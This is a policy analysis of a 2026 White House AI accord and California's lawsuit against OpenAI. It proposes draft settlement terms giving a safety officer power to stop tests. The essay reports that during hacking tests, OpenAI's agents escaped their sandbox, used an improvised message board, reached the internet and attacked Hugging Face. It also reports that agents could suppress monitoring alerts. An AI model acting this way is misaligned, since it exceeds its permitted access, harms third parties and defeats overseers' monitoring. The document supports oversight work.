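On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the name refers to AI in general. The accord describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

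Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the second layer in most detail. Each company must "empower an internal team" to check that its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and to make sure the company fixes any problems. The safeguards must cover training as well as deployment, and address the danger that models hack into other systems. In that respect the accord is broader than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal use in only some cases.

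The accord uses the verb "empower" without specifying any authority. The team presumably has to be told about the controls and to test them, since it could not check them otherwise. But the accord does not give it the power to delay a release or stop a training run, or a budget, chips or protection from dismissal. A company could meet the commitment with three employees who write a monthly memo.

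The duty to see that problems get fixed could be read more broadly. If a monitoring tool is not running, the team might argue that it cannot do its job unless testing stops until the tool works again. That argument would have been valuable at OpenAI in June. But the company could answer that the team's job is to get the tool repaired, and that managers decide whether to keep testing in the meantime.

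*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no date for the auditor's findings. The published list requires each company to "form" the internal team, and no longer includes the word "empower".

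The companies face no penalty for missing these dates. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Consumer law may still apply to what the companies tell the public. If one of them advertised that an independent team checked its models and no such team existed, the FTC or a state could call the claim deceptive. That case would be much harder to bring against a company whose team existed but had no power, because the company never promised that the team would have any.

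A state negotiating a settlement can best use the accord as a starting point. From January, each signatory should be able to say who heads its team, how many people are on it and which board committee hears from it. The state could then ask the company to give more authority to a team it had already agreed to create, which is a smaller demand than a new department. The company could no longer object that it has nobody to give the authority to.

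## Drafting terms for a safety team: California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state could use the case to ask for powers that the White House accord left out, such as the power to stop a test. As of early December 2026, no settlement was publicly known. The five terms below are illustrative and come from neither California nor OpenAI. They show how a drafter can test a clause against real events before asking a company to sign it.

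### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco against both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. Under the unfair-competition law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a whole community. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he means a danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

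Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, and that its agents also entered or attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health records. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

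That number is alarming but hard to interpret without a public list of the cases. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might count as one case, and so might the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face together. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found nothing else as severe or as large, though it had not finished its review.

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued less than seven weeks later. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta complaining that OpenAI had sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

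OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, but a judge can compare what the state requested with what OpenAI sent.

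In one respect, the suit is a better basis for governance terms than the state's 2025 memorandum, which only the nonprofit signed. A judgment in this case could bind the company too. Bonta has also made claims about how OpenAI makes decisions, so terms about who makes them would fit the case. But "culture" is too vague for a judge to correct, so the state would do better to rely on particular decisions, such as letting a test continue after an alert.

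### Why penalties alone are weak leverage

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, about a million times as much. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in its own suit over ChatGPT. Even at that rate, 80 violations would cost only $800,000.

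The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts. The first three numbers below come from accounts of the incidents, and the fourth is an assumption.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for each defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| A single action in that attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
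| A Californian whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards | 1 million (assumed) | $2.5 billion |

California courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. But in that case the state had evidence of how widely the company distributed its brochures and instructions. Against OpenAI, the state would have to show which promises about testing were misleading and how many people they reached. Few customers are likely to have read a technical document about test environments before subscribing to ChatGPT.

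The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, but the model that caused most of the damage was never on sale. An order to abate the nuisance (remove the danger) would affect OpenAI more, because a judge could restrict how it tests its models. OpenAI's managers may also want to avoid testifying about who allowed which test to continue.

OpenAI has other reasons to settle. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing it over harm from its chatbot. The company also reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and investors may worry less about a fine than about a judge's power to interrupt its research. California could therefore offer to end the suit and accept a smaller payment in return for a change in who controls testing.

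### What OpenAI's staff decided

OpenAI was using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, mostly without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) add details about what staff knew.

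| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The runs continued, and the leaders who later handled the July crash did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board to move through the network | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
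| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents had crashed an internal server | Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and began repairs |
| July 7 | Staff had dealt with the faults they knew about | They resumed the hacking tests |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent had attacked it | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
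| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | They began stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI's agents were responsible | They told the public |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, a day after the tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done. California alleges that OpenAI learned of it only because Hugging Face told the company, while OpenAI says it found out through its own alert on July 19. Which account is correct affects how bad OpenAI's monitoring looks, but in both, nobody at the company recognised the attack during its peak.

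OpenAI has conceded part of the state's case. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more useful to California because it implies that staff had enough information to act. OpenAI could reply that each of the two teams had only part of the information, and that the warnings are much easier to connect after an investigation.

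### Why release authority would not have reached the incident

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already had the power to halt the release of a model. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee had no release to halt. OpenAI did release the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but halting that release would not have prevented the model's use in an internal test.

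European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin only when a company places the model on the market. Some officials misunderstood whether the model had been released. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. But the states' demand correctly focused on testing. They asked OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that such testing was safe.

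A stricter rule on releases could even increase this kind of risk. OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It turns some safeguards off during these tests to measure what the model can do. If the committee asks for more evidence before approving a release, engineers may run more of them.

The committee could use its release authority indirectly, by refusing to approve the next product until the company fixed its test environment. To do that, it would have had to know in June that something was wrong. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the break-in. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls.

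### Five draft terms, tested against the timeline

The first term creates a protected post:

> The company will employ a safety officer who manages no product or research programme. Only a majority of the Safety and Security Committee may appoint or remove the officer, or reduce the officer's pay or duties. The committee will also appoint two deputies with the same powers and protection.

By itself, this term would probably not have changed any of the decisions. There is no public evidence that staff kept quiet in June because they feared dismissal. They seem to have misjudged what they saw. But the team that noticed the message board in May would have had one obvious person to tell, and that officer would be able to use the other terms without risking their job. The deputies are there in case the officer leaves at a bad moment, as OpenAI's head of safety systems did.

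The second term covers internal testing:

> The safety officer or a deputy may stop any training run, test or internal use of a model. Staff must stop a run at once if they find that a model has used a network, account or communication channel not permitted for that run. The run may restart only after the officer confirms in writing how this happened, what has changed, and that monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions is working. The chief executive may appeal to the committee, which will decide within 72 hours.

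The second sentence would have changed the decision of June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak. The responders had traced the alert to agents using a channel that was not supposed to exist, so they would have had to stop the test without first judging how dangerous the agents were. The power in the first sentence would have made no difference, since staff could already have stopped the test.

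However, stopping the test in June might only have postponed the attack. After the July crash, staff repaired the server, and the agents found another way out almost immediately. The condition on restarting is therefore the more important part of the term. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests, so an honest officer could not have signed the confirmation on July 7. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, but even a few hours' warning could have let staff end the test.

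The third term sets a deadline for reporting:

> Any employee who learns of an event that requires a run to stop will tell the safety officer within 24 hours. The officer will report it to every committee member within 72 hours of the employee's discovery, even if the company has not finished investigating, and will send the attorney general a copy within 15 days.

If the team made its observation by May 31, the committee would have heard by June 3, 24 days before the June alert and 34 days before the tests resumed. The July 7 decision is the one this warning would most likely have changed, because the people handling the crash would have known that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet for weeks. The warning might have made no difference if the directors had read a short note about one agent on a message board and thought it trivial.

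The attorney general's copy would cover break-ins like this one, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It would also have avoided much of the current dispute about the "full universe of incidents", because California would have had a dated report on each qualifying loss of control instead of a single total.

The fourth term gives the committee its own staff:

> The Foundation will employ at least six technical specialists who work only for the committee. They may read any test record, question any employee and hire outside investigators, without the company's approval.

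These specialists could have told the directors why the note mattered. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later reconstructed part of the incident from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. If the committee's staff had received a similar number on June 3, six specialists each reading 20 a day would have finished in 11 working days, on June 18, more than a week before the alert. They might well have asked OpenAI to stop the test before any alert. But they might also have been working on a different problem that month, so it is harder to say that this term would have changed a particular decision. It would not have helped with a choice that on-call staff had to make within hours.

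The fifth term is a certificate:

> By the last day of each quarter, the head of every research team will send the safety officer a list of events that required a run to stop, including those already resolved. Within 15 days, the chief executive and the safety officer will certify under penalty of perjury that the attached combined list includes every such event they know of.

The second quarter of 2026 ended on June 30, so the certificate was due on July 15, two days after the worst of the attack and too late for the executives' signatures to help. The teams' lists might have helped, because they would have given the officer both the May observation and the June alert a week before the tests resumed. The next certificate, due on October 15, would have given California a list covering July to September while the state was still trying to subpoena such information.

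If California could obtain only one of the five terms, it should ask for the second, which directly affects the decisions of June 27 and July 7. California would also need to write a penalty into that term, because the state's default penalty is so low. At an agreed $500,000 a day, leaving the test running from June 27 until the crash on July 4 would have cost OpenAI $3.5 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the state would also have a dated violation it could take straight back to court.

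### Objections about how the terms would work

A rule that stops tests automatically will sometimes stop them unnecessarily. Suppose OpenAI has 50 tests running at any time, and alerts stop one of them 200 times a year, for 12 hours each. The total loss would be 2,400 hours, or 100 days, equivalent to stopping all 50 tests for two days a year. By comparison, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), and the company wrote that its response had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

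Frequent false alarms could do more damage by making people careless. An officer who has seen 190 of them may sign the next restart without reading the file. The committee's specialists should therefore count the false alarms each quarter and propose a narrower trigger if nearly all the stops are pointless. The rule could also delay tests that measure dangerous abilities, so the company would know less about a model it is about to release. Engineers could shorten the delay by preparing a more isolated environment in advance, so an interrupted test can continue there once the officer approves.

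Directors usually know less about AI than the engineers whose work they would judge. Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter are exceptions on OpenAI's committee, but a settlement should not depend on who serves. The draft leaves the first decision to the officer and brings in the directors only for appointments and appeals. An appeal can still be technical, and 72 hours is a short time to learn whether a repaired server is safe. The directors could ask their own specialists and an outside group such as METR. If they remain unsure, the run stays stopped, which may occasionally delay useful research needlessly.

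Written reports create evidence, so people may stop writing them. In this lawsuit, Bonta relies on OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI engineer could reasonably conclude from this that the next warning should be given by phone instead of in writing. Larry Thompson raised a similar concern about the FTC's treatment of Meta.

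The state can reduce this problem by making silence more expensive than disclosure. Under the draft terms, OpenAI could owe nothing for an incident it reports on time and $100,000 a day for one it does not. California could also agree not to seek unfair-competition penalties for an incident OpenAI reported promptly, unless someone had hidden or ignored an earlier warning. The duty to report should depend on facts that computers record automatically, such as a connection to a forbidden network, so that there is evidence even if nobody writes a memo. Employees would still not be completely frank, because other states and private plaintiffs could sue.

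The certificate may also drive away the safety researchers the company most needs. A researcher with several job offers has little reason to take one that carries a risk of prosecution, especially after Florida named Sam Altman personally in its suit. The draft limits the risk to two signers and to statements they know are false. OpenAI could promise to pay the officer's legal costs after an honest mistake, and team leaders could submit their lists unsworn. Some good candidates would probably still decline. If the committee could not fill the post for this reason, the state could let the chief executive sign alone and have the officer send the committee an unsworn list of disagreements.

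### Objections to using a settlement

A company may fear that elected officials will choose its managers. Attorneys general often run for higher office, and a politician who could appoint OpenAI's safety officer might reward an ally or try to influence the company's models' output about an election. The draft therefore leaves the appointment to the committee and gives the state only reports. The state could still use those reports to harass the company, as X alleges the FTC did with its questions about journalists. A settlement could limit follow-up questions to the incident, the people who decided how to respond, and the repairs.

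OpenAI might also face different demands from different states. Alabama sent its own subpoena in August, and the fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests and protect employees who report harm. If each state negotiated its own safety officer, it would be unclear which officer could restart a run. California could invite the other states to join its settlement and receive the same reports, but it cannot make them accept. OpenAI might therefore settle with California and still have to defend a similar suit elsewhere.

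Pusateri's complaint that California is singling out OpenAI is partly right. Models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other organisations' systems during testing, and the state has not announced a similar suit against either company. If OpenAI had to stop its tests while a less careful competitor continued, the competitor could gain time. Safety might then get worse overall, even if every clause worked as intended.

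The danger is small for the draft terms, since stopping one test for twelve hours is unlikely to decide which company leads the industry. A long ban on training would pose a greater danger. OpenAI's incident also appears to have been the most serious of those disclosed, which gives the state a reason to start with OpenAI. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The settlement could provide that any later California statute on internal testing replaces the matching term, so OpenAI would eventually follow the same rules as its competitors. A statute would be fairer from the beginning, but the legislature would have to pass one, and the state already has a case against OpenAI.

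OpenAI can also argue in court that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already made the needed changes. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of all tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and testing. It is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These reforms are substantial and address the decisions of June 27 and July 7 quite directly.

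California responds that OpenAI made these rules alone and can relax them without anyone else's agreement. The company paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint. The pause may have been the right length, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI's October disclosure about agents suppressing alerts also weakens its argument, since most of its reforms depend on monitoring. The company deserves some credit for finding and publishing the problem.

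OpenAI's voluntary rules should make a settlement easier to negotiate, because California could start from their text. The 30-minute rule applies only to the "most severe" alerts, and OpenAI's staff decide which alerts those are. On June 27 the responders underestimated an alert whose cause they had already found. California could propose keeping the rule and adding one sentence: "An alert is severe whenever a model has used a network, account or communication channel that its run does not permit."
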